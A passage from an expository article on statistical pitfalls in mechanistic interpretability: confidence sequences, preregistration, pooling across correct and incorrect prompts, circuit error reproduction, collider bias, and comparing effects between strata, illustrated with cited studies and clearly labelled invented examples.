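The shares $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$ over all possible sample sizes, so the chance that at least one interval misses is at most $\delta$, by the same reasoning as in Holm's proof.

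| Observations | 95% half-width, fixed sample size | 95% half-width, valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Both formulas are conservative because they allow for the most variable scores possible. Asiaee's second version adapts to the observed variation by imagining a bet against each candidate mean $m$. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, and after $n$ scores $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ it is

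$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is a stake chosen before seeing $Y_t$. If $m$ is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The 95 percent sequence therefore drops every $m$ whose capital has reached 20. When scores vary little, the capital for wrong values grows quickly and the interval narrows.

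Asiaee tested this on circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The mean recovery score ranged from 0.959 to 0.972, where 1 is full recovery. After 2,000 samples, the half-width was about 0.070 with the simple version and 0.005 with betting. For the 13-head circuit, establishing a mean recovery of at least 0.90 took 102 samples with betting and 1,875 with the simple version. Establishing at least 0.95 took 357 samples with betting, while 2,000 were not enough with the simple version.

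In a separate check on an image classifier, Asiaee looked at the interval after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the betting interval at the stopping point contained the true value 96.6 percent of the time, so the guarantee held despite repeated checks and early stopping.

The method also lets researchers sample more often from interventions where they expect failures, then weight the results to keep the estimand the same. In Asiaee's tests, this rarely saved effort. For an explanation with a fidelity near 0.92, sampling guided by past failures needed a median of 3,800 samples to establish that fidelity was above 0.90, compared with 1,217 for ordinary random sampling.

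Scanning many components still requires a correction, and Asiaee suggests dividing $\delta$ by the number of components. With the simple version and 2,000 samples, correcting for 12 sites increases the half-width only from 0.070 to 0.074. The larger limitation for a small study is that the guarantee does not cover retrained models. Treating five seeds as the observations gives a half-width of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too wide to be useful. Raw logit differences also have no fixed bounds, so researchers would have to clip them, which changes the estimand, or use a version with other assumptions.

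### Predictions fixed in advance

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by writing down the claim, the family of tests and the test itself before collecting the data used to evaluate the claim. After an exploratory phase, *Phantom Paradoxes* froze its hypotheses, unit of analysis, statistics and correction for multiple tests before running a confirmation study. The paper states that this is not a preregistration predating all its data, because the hypothesis came from the exploratory phase. The frozen plan still prevents the researchers from adjusting the analysis to fit the confirmation results.

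Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a stricter procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. It has three stages:

1. Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and only then generate the test data and check the prediction on models that played no part in forming it.
2. Intervene on the mechanism with proper controls, varying the strength of the intervention and reporting effect sizes and possible confounds.
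3. Test whether the claim still holds in conditions unlike the original ones, without retuning any settings.

Bugaud tried this approach on Elman networks, an early and simple type of recurrent neural network. Predictions about 300 newly trained models reached an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses did not meet their registered thresholds. This is encouraging because it shows the thresholds were strict enough to rule out ideas that had seemed worth testing.

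The first stage also solves the problem that held-out prompts leave open, because it uses newly trained models with new seeds. This is much easier with small recurrent networks than with language models, and few groups could train 300 language models. The invented group could still use its first five models to choose a site, register the prediction that patching it lowers the logit difference, and train five more models. One test on the new models would then need no correction for the 12 sites, and the new estimate would not be affected by the luck that made the site look best in the first five.

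## What is lost when correct and incorrect cases are pooled?

Suppose the invented group trains its five new models, patches the site it chose in advance, and finds a mean effect of 0.10 instead of 0.40. This could look like a failed replication even if the site works the same way in both sets of models and the new ones just answer fewer prompts correctly.

### The pooled effect is a weighted average

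The correct stratum is the set of prompts that a model answers correctly in its unpatched run, and the error stratum is the set that it answers incorrectly. A mean over all $n$ prompts adds up the effects in both strata and divides by $n$. The sum for each stratum is its number of prompts times its mean, so if $a$ is the model's accuracy,

$$\bar e=\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{correct}}e_i+\sum_{\text{errors}}e_i\Bigr)=a\,\bar e_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,\bar e_{\text{error}}$$

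Suppose the mean effect at the best site is 0.60 on the 160 prompts that each of the first five models gets right and −0.40 on the 40 it gets wrong (these effects are also invented). The pooled effect is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × (−0.40) = 0.40. A reader who sees only this average can't tell that the site supports the correct answer when the models succeed and works against it when they fail.

The pooled effect also depends on accuracy, even if both stratum effects stay the same.

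| Accuracy | Effect on correct prompts | Effect on errors | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

Each percentage point of accuracy changes the pooled effect by 0.01, so a seven-point difference shifts it by one standard error. The same problem affects comparisons between small and large models, early and late checkpoints, or easy and hard prompts. Researchers might report that a site "becomes important" during training when only the accuracy has changed. Pooling can also hide a real change. If accuracy rose from 50 to 80 percent while the effect on correct prompts fell from 0.60 to 0.225, the pooled effect would stay at 0.10.

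If the group needs one number to compare models, it can use the same stratum weights for all of them. With half the weight on each stratum, the old and new models both score 0.10.

It should still report the strata separately, with seed-level intervals. The following values are invented and agree with the five seed means given earlier.

| Seed | All prompts | Correct | Errors | Correct minus errors |
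|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.70 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 1.00 |
| 95% t-interval | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.74 | −0.84 to 0.04 | 0.69 to 1.31 |

The interval for errors just includes zero, so the group can't be confident that the site works against the correct answer on errors. But it can be confident that the effect differs between the strata, because the interval for the difference is far from zero. The group should test this difference directly, because a significant effect in one stratum but not the other would not establish it.

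### Which answer the score favours

The negative effect on errors depends on defining the logit difference as the correct answer's score minus the wrong one's. With only two candidate answers, the model makes an error when this difference is negative. On one such prompt, the difference might be −1.0 in the unpatched run and −0.6 in the patched one, which gives an effect of −0.40.

The group could instead subtract in the direction of the model's own answer. This changes nothing on correct prompts. On errors, the model's answer is the wrong one, so the two differences become 1.0 and 0.6 and the effect becomes +0.40. The pooled effect is then 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56.

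Both numbers are valid, but 0.40 measures how much the site helps the models do the task, while 0.56 measures how much it supports whatever answer they give. A site that passes on evidence for the final decision, whether that evidence is good or bad, could look harmful on incorrect cases by the first score and equally important on correct and incorrect cases by the second.

Reversing the sign works only when there are two candidate answers. Suppose the correct answer is "Paris", the wrong answer used for comparison is "Rome", and the model answers "London". The difference between "Paris" and "Rome" may be positive even though the model is wrong, and an effect on that difference doesn't explain why the model answered "London". Studying that error requires comparing "London" with "Paris".

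Researchers who evaluate circuits similarly choose between measuring how well a circuit does the task and how far it is from the full model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures the first with the circuit performance ratio and the second with the circuit-model distance. Nikankin and colleagues tested their sign filter on both scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using the distance to explain a model's full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. However, both scores are based on averages over prompts, so a circuit can match the model's average preference without making the same mistakes.

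### Do circuits reproduce a model's errors?

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this directly. They ran each circuit with everything outside it ablated, took the candidate answer with the highest logit, and compared it with the full model's answer. They then calculated the rate of agreement in each stratum:

$$A_{\text{correct}}=P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{model correct})\qquad A_{\text{error}}=P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{model wrong})$$

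When the model answers incorrectly, a circuit agrees with it only if it gives the same wrong answer. A correct answer or a different wrong answer counts as a disagreement.

They used three groups of tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, with the two names in the sentence as candidates. The model made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts.
- The docstring task in a four-layer model, with 14 candidates. The model made 3,536 errors on 10,000 prompts.
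- Six combinations of model and task from *MIB*, covering multiple-choice science questions and subtraction, with 56 to 271 errors each.

The analysis excluded the Greater-Than task because an earlier study had reported no errors on it, and two other *MIB* tasks because the models made only five and seven errors on them.

The table shows results for IOI under mean ablation, which replaces activations outside the circuit with averages. The average score is the circuit's mean logit difference, rescaled so that 0 matches an empty circuit and 1 matches the full model.

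| Circuit | Average score | Agreement on correct prompts | Agreement on errors | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 84.3 (82.0–86.6) |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 85.5 (83.3–87.6) |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 57.4 (54.2–60.6) |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 86.9 (85.2–88.5) |

Researchers found one circuit manually and the other three with automatic methods. Each automatic method selected its circuit to match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts the model got wrong, so the gap did not come from rewarding correct answers.

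With only two candidate names, a circuit that disagrees with the model when the model is wrong must have given the correct answer. The manual circuit therefore solves about 85 percent of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. On all prompts, it would be about 99.4 percent accurate, compared with 99.1 percent for the model. A rule that always gave the correct name would agree with the model on every prompt the model gets right and none that it gets wrong, and the manual circuit comes close to this. High agreement on the prompts the model gets right may therefore show only that the circuit and the model can both do the task.

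The average scores show some signs of a problem. Scores of 1.17 and 1.49 mean that two of the circuits produce a stronger preference for the correct name than the model does, perhaps because they lack components that reduce it. But the manual circuit's score of 0.96 looks nearly perfect.

Zhang and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling the prompts 10,000 times with the circuits fixed, so the intervals don't cover newly discovered circuits or retrained models. The intervals are probably also too narrow for new sentence templates, because the prompts came from only 15 template families. Still, this kind of sampling error can't explain gaps of 57 to 87 points.

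### When the gap was small or reversed

The results depended considerably on the ablation method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced activations with those from another prompt (resampling), the manual IOI circuit's agreement on errors rose to 40.6 percent and its agreement on correct prompts fell to 91.2 percent. The highest agreement on IOI errors was 51.4 percent, for the EAP-IG circuit under resampling.

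The docstring results were more mixed.

| Docstring circuit | Replacement values | Average score | Correct prompts | Errors | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Averages | 1.02 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 41.3 (39.4 to 43.1) |
| Manual | Another prompt | 0.77 | 47.2% | 38.9% | 8.2 (6.2 to 10.2) |
| EAP-IG | Averages | 0.65 | 65.6% | 69.4% | −3.8 (−5.7 to −1.9) |
| EAP-IG | Another prompt | 0.84 | 66.3% | 66.3% | 0.0 (−2.0 to 2.0) |
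| EAP-IG | Learned constants | 1.04 | 89.9% | 60.0% | 29.9 (28.2 to 31.7) |

The manual circuit's gap fell from 41.3 to 8.2 points mainly because the circuit became worse on correct prompts. A small gap alone therefore doesn't show that a circuit is good, and a paper needs to report both rates. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers when the replacement values were averages. In this setting it had the lowest average score in the table but the highest agreement on errors, so choosing a circuit by average score would have ruled out the one that best reproduced the model's mistakes.

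Because the docstring task has 14 candidates, a circuit can also fail to reproduce the model's error by giving a different wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording how often this happens. A circuit that gives the correct answer may be missing whatever caused the model's error, whereas one that gives another wrong answer may be damaged.

The *MIB* results show that pooled scores can hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, even when errors are common. For Gemma-2 2B on the harder science questions, errors made up 38.4 percent of the examples used to find the circuit. Averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits had a performance ratio of 1.00 and a distance from the model of 0.05, where 0 is ideal. But the circuit with 1 percent of the edges reproduced 80.3 percent of the correct answers and 54.4 percent of the errors. Part of the gap on such tasks arises because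 errors are often close decisions that a small disturbance can reverse.

### Why an average hides rare errors

Rare errors have very little weight in an average. If the invented study had the same stratum effects but GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI, the pooled effect would be 0.59. This is almost the same as the 0.60 for correct prompts, even though the site has the opposite effect on errors.

Zhang and colleagues extended the manual IOI circuit, which has 26 attention heads at specific token positions. They searched 3,574 possible additions, added 63, and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts. The model got 225 of these prompts wrong.

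| | Manual circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on 25,775 correct prompts | 99.34% | 98.93% |
| Agreement on 225 errors | 14.2% | 75.1% |
| Agreement on all prompts | 98.6% | 98.7% |

The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts. Overall agreement rose by only 0.1 points, although agreement on errors increased fivefold, to 75.1 percent. A researcher who looked only at the overall figure would see no reason to prefer the larger circuit. With 225 errors, the 75.1 percent has a margin of about 6 points if the prompts are independent, which is small compared with the improvement.

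A larger circuit might reproduce more errors because it contains more of the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the extension with random additions of matching structure, which reproduced 17 to 41 percent of errors. They also added a constant to the repeated name's logit in the manual circuit, tuned to lose the same number of correct answers as the extension. This circuit reproduced 20.4 percent of errors. The chosen heads are therefore much more informative than extra size or a general bias towards the wrong name. The loss on correct prompts is less certain, because it was 0.85 points on another 5,200 prompts, above the limit of 0.5 they had set.

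### Giving errors more weight

A simpler remedy is to give errors more weight in the circuit search. In a separate experiment with ACDC on IOI, Zhang and colleagues gave the existing errors half the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent. In 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Using 500 different errors and 500 correct prompts gave similar results, with 44.2 percent agreement on errors and 91.4 percent on correct prompts.

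They also tried calculating the replacement activations from errors. This improved agreement on errors, but shifting the logits towards the repeated name worked at least as well. Better agreement on errors may therefore mean only that the circuit now makes more mistakes of the right kind. This improvement needs to be compared with that of a simple bias, just as a patching effect needs to be compared with a null model.

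### What misled the model

Zhang and colleagues studied the 137 newly reproduced errors to find out how the added heads cause them. One prompt was "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Courtney".

In the manual circuit, some heads copy a name to the output, and inhibition heads make them less likely to copy the repeated name. Some of the added heads read the object, here "bone", and change what the inhibition heads pass on. When Zhang and colleagues patched this changed signal into the manual circuit, the circuit made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the information that the added heads read from the object with information from "snack" restored the correct answer on 107 prompts. On 68 of those, the correction disappeared when they kept the inhibition heads'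 output fixed, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads.

A second route, through five heads in the first layer, changes how later heads find the correct name. Patching it alone reproduced 35 of the errors. These experiments are good evidence for how particular words lead GPT-2 small to the wrong name, but they don't show which property of the object matters.

An earlier study, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), also found that the object matters. It looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differed most from the model's. For the IOI circuit, many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the largest difference was more than five standard deviations above the average. The study found no comparable failures in the Greater-Than circuit. Its method doesn't require the model to make errors, so it can reveal gaps in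 a circuit even on tasks the model always gets right.

### Sound and faulty mechanisms in the same model

Circuits may miss errors because a model's components compete. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models close brackets in code. A line such as `print(str(str(123` needs three closing brackets, which the models can produce as one token. All seven models were perfect with one or two brackets. Most had low accuracy with three or four, and the four GPT-2 models never got four right.

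Rai and colleagues converted each component's output directly into scores for the four possible bracket tokens and checked whether the correct token scored highest. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b scored the correct token highest almost every time, whether the line needed one, two, three or four brackets. The full model averaged 96 percent accuracy. Only 34 of the model's 1,024 heads reached 70 percent accuracy for at least one number of brackets, and 27 of those did so for just one. Most components raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the correct one.

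Rai and colleagues call the reliable components sound mechanisms and the unreliable ones faulty mechanisms, and argue that errors occur when the faulty ones outweigh the sound ones. To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent on three and four brackets. GPT-2 small was the exception, since boosting even 60 heads did not bring it close to 100 percent on four brackets.

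These results are less decisive than they look. For each number of brackets, all 150 test prompts came from a single template and differed only in a three-digit number. They are so alike that a model could easily go from failing all of them to passing all of them. In arithmetic, where the prompts varied more, the largest gain was about 20 percentage points. The experiment also shows only that strengthening sound components is enough to correct the errors. To show that faulty components cause the errors, researchers would have to weaken those components and see whether the errors disappear.

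If the account is right, sound components outweigh faulty ones on correct prompts, so a search limited to those prompts for components that support the correct answer will find the sound ones and may leave out the faulty ones. When researchers run the resulting circuit alone, without the faulty components, it succeeds where the full model fails. The reliable head in CodeLlama-7b is an extreme example, since a "circuit" made of that one head would do the task better than the model but explain none of its errors. The IOI circuits behave similarly.

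Studying only correct prompts is common. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the usual workflow for finding a circuit by hand starts with a behaviour the model performs well, so that the mechanism is reliably present. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, patches only prompt pairs whose logit difference is positive on the clean prompt and drops by more than 0.5 on the corrupted one. This makes sense for measuring how much of a behaviour a patch restores, because there must be something to restore. But the resulting claim should be about how the model succeeds and should not imply that the same mechanism explains its failures.

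### Other groups that pooling hides

Averages can hide other differences between prompts in the same way. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note on the forum LessWrong, describes an autoencoder feature that seemed important for IOI. Intervening on it had the expected effect on average, but the note's author found that the feature was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and not when "Mary" came first. In a dataset split equally between the two orders, an effect of 0.80 in one and zero in the other would average 0.40.

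The author met the same problem with steering vectors. The average probability of the desired answer rose smoothly with steering strength, but the probability fell for a sizeable fraction of examples. The author recommends reporting the variance with the mean, but warns that trying many explanations for the variance starts to look like p-hacking, or running analyses until one is significant. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the groups in advance. Correctness and prompt order are natural choices because they are known before any patching.

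Pooling can distort correlations more than means. A pooled mean always lies between the group means, but a pooled correlation can be larger than every within-group correlation, or have the opposite sign.

Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, asked whether a model's activations could predict which examples would benefit from a larger model. The study used 9,000 examples in 15 African languages, and the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One candidate predictor was angular dispersion, which measures how widely the activation vectors for a text's tokens spread in direction. Its correlation with the gain in the correct answer's probability was 0.296 across all examples, but the combined correlation within languages was only 0.061. About 76 percent of the variation in angular dispersion was between languages,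 so the pooled correlation mostly reflected which language an example was in.

Pooling also hid a relationship involving effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that the activations occupy. Its correlation was −0.009 when pooled but −0.127 within languages. Researchers who selected measures by their pooled correlations would have kept the weaker predictor and dropped the stronger one. Ogunade also tested whether the share of variation between languages could predict how misleading a pooled correlation would be. This share was a strong predictor in the first model (0.917) but a weak one in two others (0.133 in each), so researchers still need to calculate the correlations within groups.

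*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reports a correlation that changed sign when data from three models were pooled. A measure of similarity between languages correlated positively with transfer performance within each model (0.60, 0.37 and 0.51), but the pooled correlation was −0.18. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurred because the model with the highest similarity values also had the worst performance overall.

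The groups that cause the problem may be less obvious than languages or models. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expected a model to make more errors on two-step questions when its representations of the concepts involved were closely aligned. They therefore expected a negative correlation between alignment and correctness, but the pooled correlation was positive (0.178) because representations clustered by question type and the clusters differed in both alignment and accuracy. After Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average representation, the correlation became negative (−0.210), as predicted.

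Pooling does not always mislead. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) repeats its correlations within each configuration of its synthetic data. Two of the correlations hardly changed, while a third disappeared.

The invented group could make the same mistake with correctness. Under the variances assumed earlier, the effects at one site have a variance of 0.36 across the 200 prompts of a single model. The difference between the strata accounts for 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.00² = 0.16 of that, or 44 percent. A measure that only separated correct prompts from errors would therefore correlate with the patching effect at √0.44, or about 0.67. It would look like a strong predictor of the prompts on which the site matters, but it could not predict any of the variation within either stratum.

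## How can splitting by correctness itself mislead?

Reporting results separately for correct and incorrect answers avoids the problems of pooling but creates new ones. Unlike a prompt's language, which is fixed before the model runs, correctness depends on the model's output, so the computation under study partly determines which group each prompt falls into.

### An association created by selection

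Suppose that half of all prompts are easy and that a site is strong on half of them, independently of whether the prompt is easy. Patching has an effect of 1 where the site is strong and 0 where it is weak. The model answers correctly if the prompt is easy, the site is strong, or both.

| Prompt | Site | Share of prompts | Effect | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strong | 1/4 | 1 | Correct |
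| Easy | Weak | 1/4 | 0 | Correct |
| Hard | Strong | 1/4 | 1 | Correct |
| Hard | Weak | 1/4 | 0 | Wrong |

Over all prompts, the mean effect is 0.5 for both easy and hard ones. Among the prompts the model answered correctly, the site is strong in half of the easy cases and all of the hard ones, so the mean effect is 0.5 on easy prompts and 1.0 on hard ones, and ease and strength have a correlation of −0.5. This difference appears because the model got the hard prompts with a weak site wrong, which excludes them from the correct cases. Researchers who looked only at correct cases would wrongly conclude that the model relies on the site more when the task is hard.

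Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as correctness here, a collider. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits students for academic ability, sporting ability or both. The two abilities will be negatively correlated among its students even if they are unrelated among applicants. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn in *Collider scope* that selection can distort associations as well as averages, though researchers often expect it to distort only averages.

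The mean effect over correct prompts, 2/3 in this example, still accurately describes those prompts. But it is a mistake to use patterns within the stratum to explain when the site matters. To check such a pattern, the group can look for it over all prompts, using a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model's answer, such as sentence length.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) applies this argument to tests of whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out. A model can reach a correct answer through that reasoning or by a shortcut. Looking only at correct answers can therefore create a correlation between relying on the reasoning and having a shortcut available, even among equally difficult questions.

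The paper also identifies difficulty as a confounder, because it affects both whether the model is correct and how its answer responds to an intervention. Difficulty could also confound the comparison in the invented study, where the effect at the best site was 1.00 higher on correct prompts than on errors. The prompts the model got wrong are probably harder, and the effect at that site may be smaller on hard prompts whether or not the model gets them right.

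### Fix the strata before patching

Prompts should be classified as correct or incorrect by the model's answers in the unpatched run. Suppose ten prompts all have an unpatched logit difference of 1.0, and patching lowers it by 0.2 on five of them and by 1.5 on the other five. The model originally answers all ten correctly, so the mean effect on correct prompts is 0.85. Sorting the prompts by the patched answers would instead give an effect of 0.2 on correct prompts and 1.5 on incorrect ones. The patched site would then seem to matter more when the model fails, although the patch caused those failures.

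Sorting prompts by the patched answers would also give each of the 12 sites its own strata, so results for different sites would come from different sets of prompts. Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing the prompts once, by the full model's answers, and using those strata for every circuit, circuit size and ablation method.

Comparisons between versions of a model can have the same flaw. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examines a common measure of bias, the share of answered questions that get a stereotyped answer. If training changes which questions the model answers, this share can change even if the model's preferences don't. The paper therefore tabulates how the outcome of each of 8,139 ambiguous questions differs between two versions of the model.

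The invented group can do the same for patching by reporting, for example, that a patch turned 12 of the 160 correct answers wrong and 3 of the 40 wrong answers correct. Changes in correctness are a legitimate result of an intervention, provided the group doesn't also use them to define the strata.

### Two models have different correct sets

Each of the five invented models answers 160 prompts correctly, but not necessarily the same 160. Two models' results in the correct stratum can therefore differ because the prompts differ, even if the site works identically on every prompt they share. The remedy is to group the prompts by the four possible joint outcomes for the two models. The following numbers for seeds 1 and 2 are invented and agree with the stratum means given earlier.

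| Which model is correct | Prompts | Effect in seed 1 | Effect in seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 140 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Seed 1 only | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Seed 2 only | 20 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 20 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The site has the same mean effect in the seed 1 and seed 2 models on the 140 prompts that both answer correctly. The models differ only on the 20 prompts that seed 2 alone gets right, where the site supports the correct answer in one model and works against it in the other. Comparing the two correct strata would miss this, because those 20 prompts are in only one of them. The mean effects on correct prompts, 0.55 for seed 1 and 0.65 for seed 2, suggest only that the site is slightly more important in seed 2.

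Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, used a similar table to study how models choose an agent's next action. They asked 18 systems to choose an action in each of 19,663 situations and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situation. The four outcomes depend on whether all the facts were right and whether the action was right. They caution that a conditional rate, such as action accuracy when all the facts are right, also depends on which situations it covers, because different systems get the facts right in different situations. They therefore interpret these rates alongside the full table.

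Two of their systems, JEV and Perplexity Decider-27B, each got both the facts and the action right in 66.0 percent of situations, and only the facts right in another 17.3 percent. When they got at least one fact wrong, JEV still chose the right action 62 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for Decider. Part of this gap exists because Decider refused some long inputs, and each refusal counted as wrong on both the facts and the action. The gap therefore does not measure only how well the systems choose actions after misreading the facts.

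Five models have 32 possible combinations of correct and incorrect answers, too many to analyze separately with 200 prompts. It is more practical to group prompts by how many models answer them correctly, or to compare the models only on prompts that all five get right. If errors were independent, all five would get about 66 of the 200 prompts right (0.8⁵ × 200). The number is probably higher because models tend to fail on the same prompts. Li and colleagues examined cases where one of 14 competent fast systems got every fact right but chose the wrong action. In 56 percent of these cases, at least 7 of the 14 systems failed in the same way in the same situation, compared with 16 percent expected by chance. Comparing models on prompts they all get right is fair, but it covers only prompts that are manageable for every model.

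### Errors are often close decisions

A model's margin is the gap between the scores of its top two candidate answers. Errors often have small margins, so a circuit that is slightly inaccurate everywhere may reproduce fewer errors than correct answers, even if it includes the mechanisms that cause the model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error, where possible, with a correct prompt whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's. On the harder set of science questions (ARC-Challenge), a circuit with 2 percent of the edges of Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0 percent of all the model's correct answers and 54.9 percent of its errors, but only 46.7 percent of the matched correct answers. The circuit did no worse on errors than on correct answers with similar margins, so the original gap of 25 points is weak evidence that it has particular trouble with errors.

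The gap persisted in other settings. For indirect object identification, all 12 combinations of circuit and ablation method still had gaps after matching, from 21.6 to 88.2 points. For the docstring task, 10 of the 12 combinations did. The Gemma-2 2B circuits for the easier science questions had gaps of 15.3 to 21.2 points at three sizes. The gap for the manual indirect object identification circuit fell only from 84.3 to 80.1 points, so close decisions can't explain why that circuit misses most of GPT-2 small's errors.

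Matching can discard many errors. It kept 805 of 884 errors on indirect object identification and nearly all of those on the docstring task, but only 20 of 56 on subtraction. A matched result for subtraction therefore describes only the errors with a correct counterpart, about a third of the total. A paper should report how many errors matching kept and give the unmatched rates too, because a circuit that misses close errors still fails to reproduce them.

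Patching effects have a related problem that matching on the size of the margin doesn't solve. An effect is the unpatched logit difference minus the patched one, so the gap between the strata is

$$\bar e_{\text{correct}}-\bar e_{\text{error}}=\bigl(\overline{\text{LD}}^{\,\text{unpatched}}_{\text{correct}}-\overline{\text{LD}}^{\,\text{unpatched}}_{\text{error}}\bigr)-\bigl(\overline{\text{LD}}^{\,\text{patched}}_{\text{correct}}-\overline{\text{LD}}^{\,\text{patched}}_{\text{error}}\bigr)$$

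With two candidate answers, the first bracket is always positive, because the sign of the unpatched logit difference determines whether a prompt counts as correct. If a patch erases most of what the model has computed about the answer, the second bracket will be small, and the effect will be larger on correct prompts whatever mechanism produced the answers.

If the mean unpatched logit difference in the invented study is 3.0 on correct prompts and −2.0 on errors, the effects of 0.60 and −0.40 are both 20 percent of the unpatched difference. The site may simply carry a fifth of the evidence for whichever answer the model gives, right or wrong. The group should report the mean unpatched and patched differences in each stratum alongside the effects. If it also reports a proportion, it should divide the mean effect by the mean unpatched difference, because ratios for single prompts are unstable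 when some unpatched differences are close to zero.

### Significant in one stratum but not the other

Suppose that at another site in one model the mean effect is 0.10 on both correct prompts and errors, with a standard deviation of 0.45 in each group. The standard error is 0.45/√160, or about 0.035, on correct prompts and 0.45/√40, or about 0.071, on errors, twice as large because there are a quarter as many errors. The p-values are about 0.005 and 0.17. A group that wrote "the site matters when the model is correct but not when it is wrong" would be claiming a difference between two identical effects.

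Researchers often make this mistake in other fields. In a trial described in *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience*, the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect in a trust game (one-tailed p = 0.04) but not in a game involving only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* found that 111 of 200 articles had tested the effect in their title separately in males and females and treated the different p-values as evidence of a sex difference.

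*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists this error, and the remedy is to test the difference itself. For one model, the strata contain different prompts, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{correct}}^2+\text{SE}_{\text{error}}^2}$. In the example, this is 0.079 and the interval for the difference runs from about −0.16 to 0.16, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with a difference larger than the effect itself.

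For a claim about the training recipe, the group should use a paired t-interval over the five models, which for its best site runs from 0.69 to 1.31. Treating the two sets of five means as unrelated would have given a wider interval, from 0.57 to 1.43.

The test rules out chance variation between seeds, but a clear difference between correct and incorrect cases could still come from difficulty, small margins or the way the effect is calculated, rather than from correctness.

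### When is it reasonable to study only correct prompts?

Discarding the errors ensures a defined behaviour to explain. It also gives cleaner contrasts, since a model may fail a task for many unrelated reasons. Whether discarding them is reasonable depends on the research question.

Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, asked whether a model's internal state can be disturbed even when it makes the right choice. They showed five vision-language models an image with two captions, one accurate and one with a changed object, attribute or relation. They therefore kept an item only if the model chose the accurate caption in both orders, which left 78.7 to 84.9 percent of the items. They measured how far the state just before the answer moved when they changed the second caption. In every model, a change of meaning moved it further than a change of wording.

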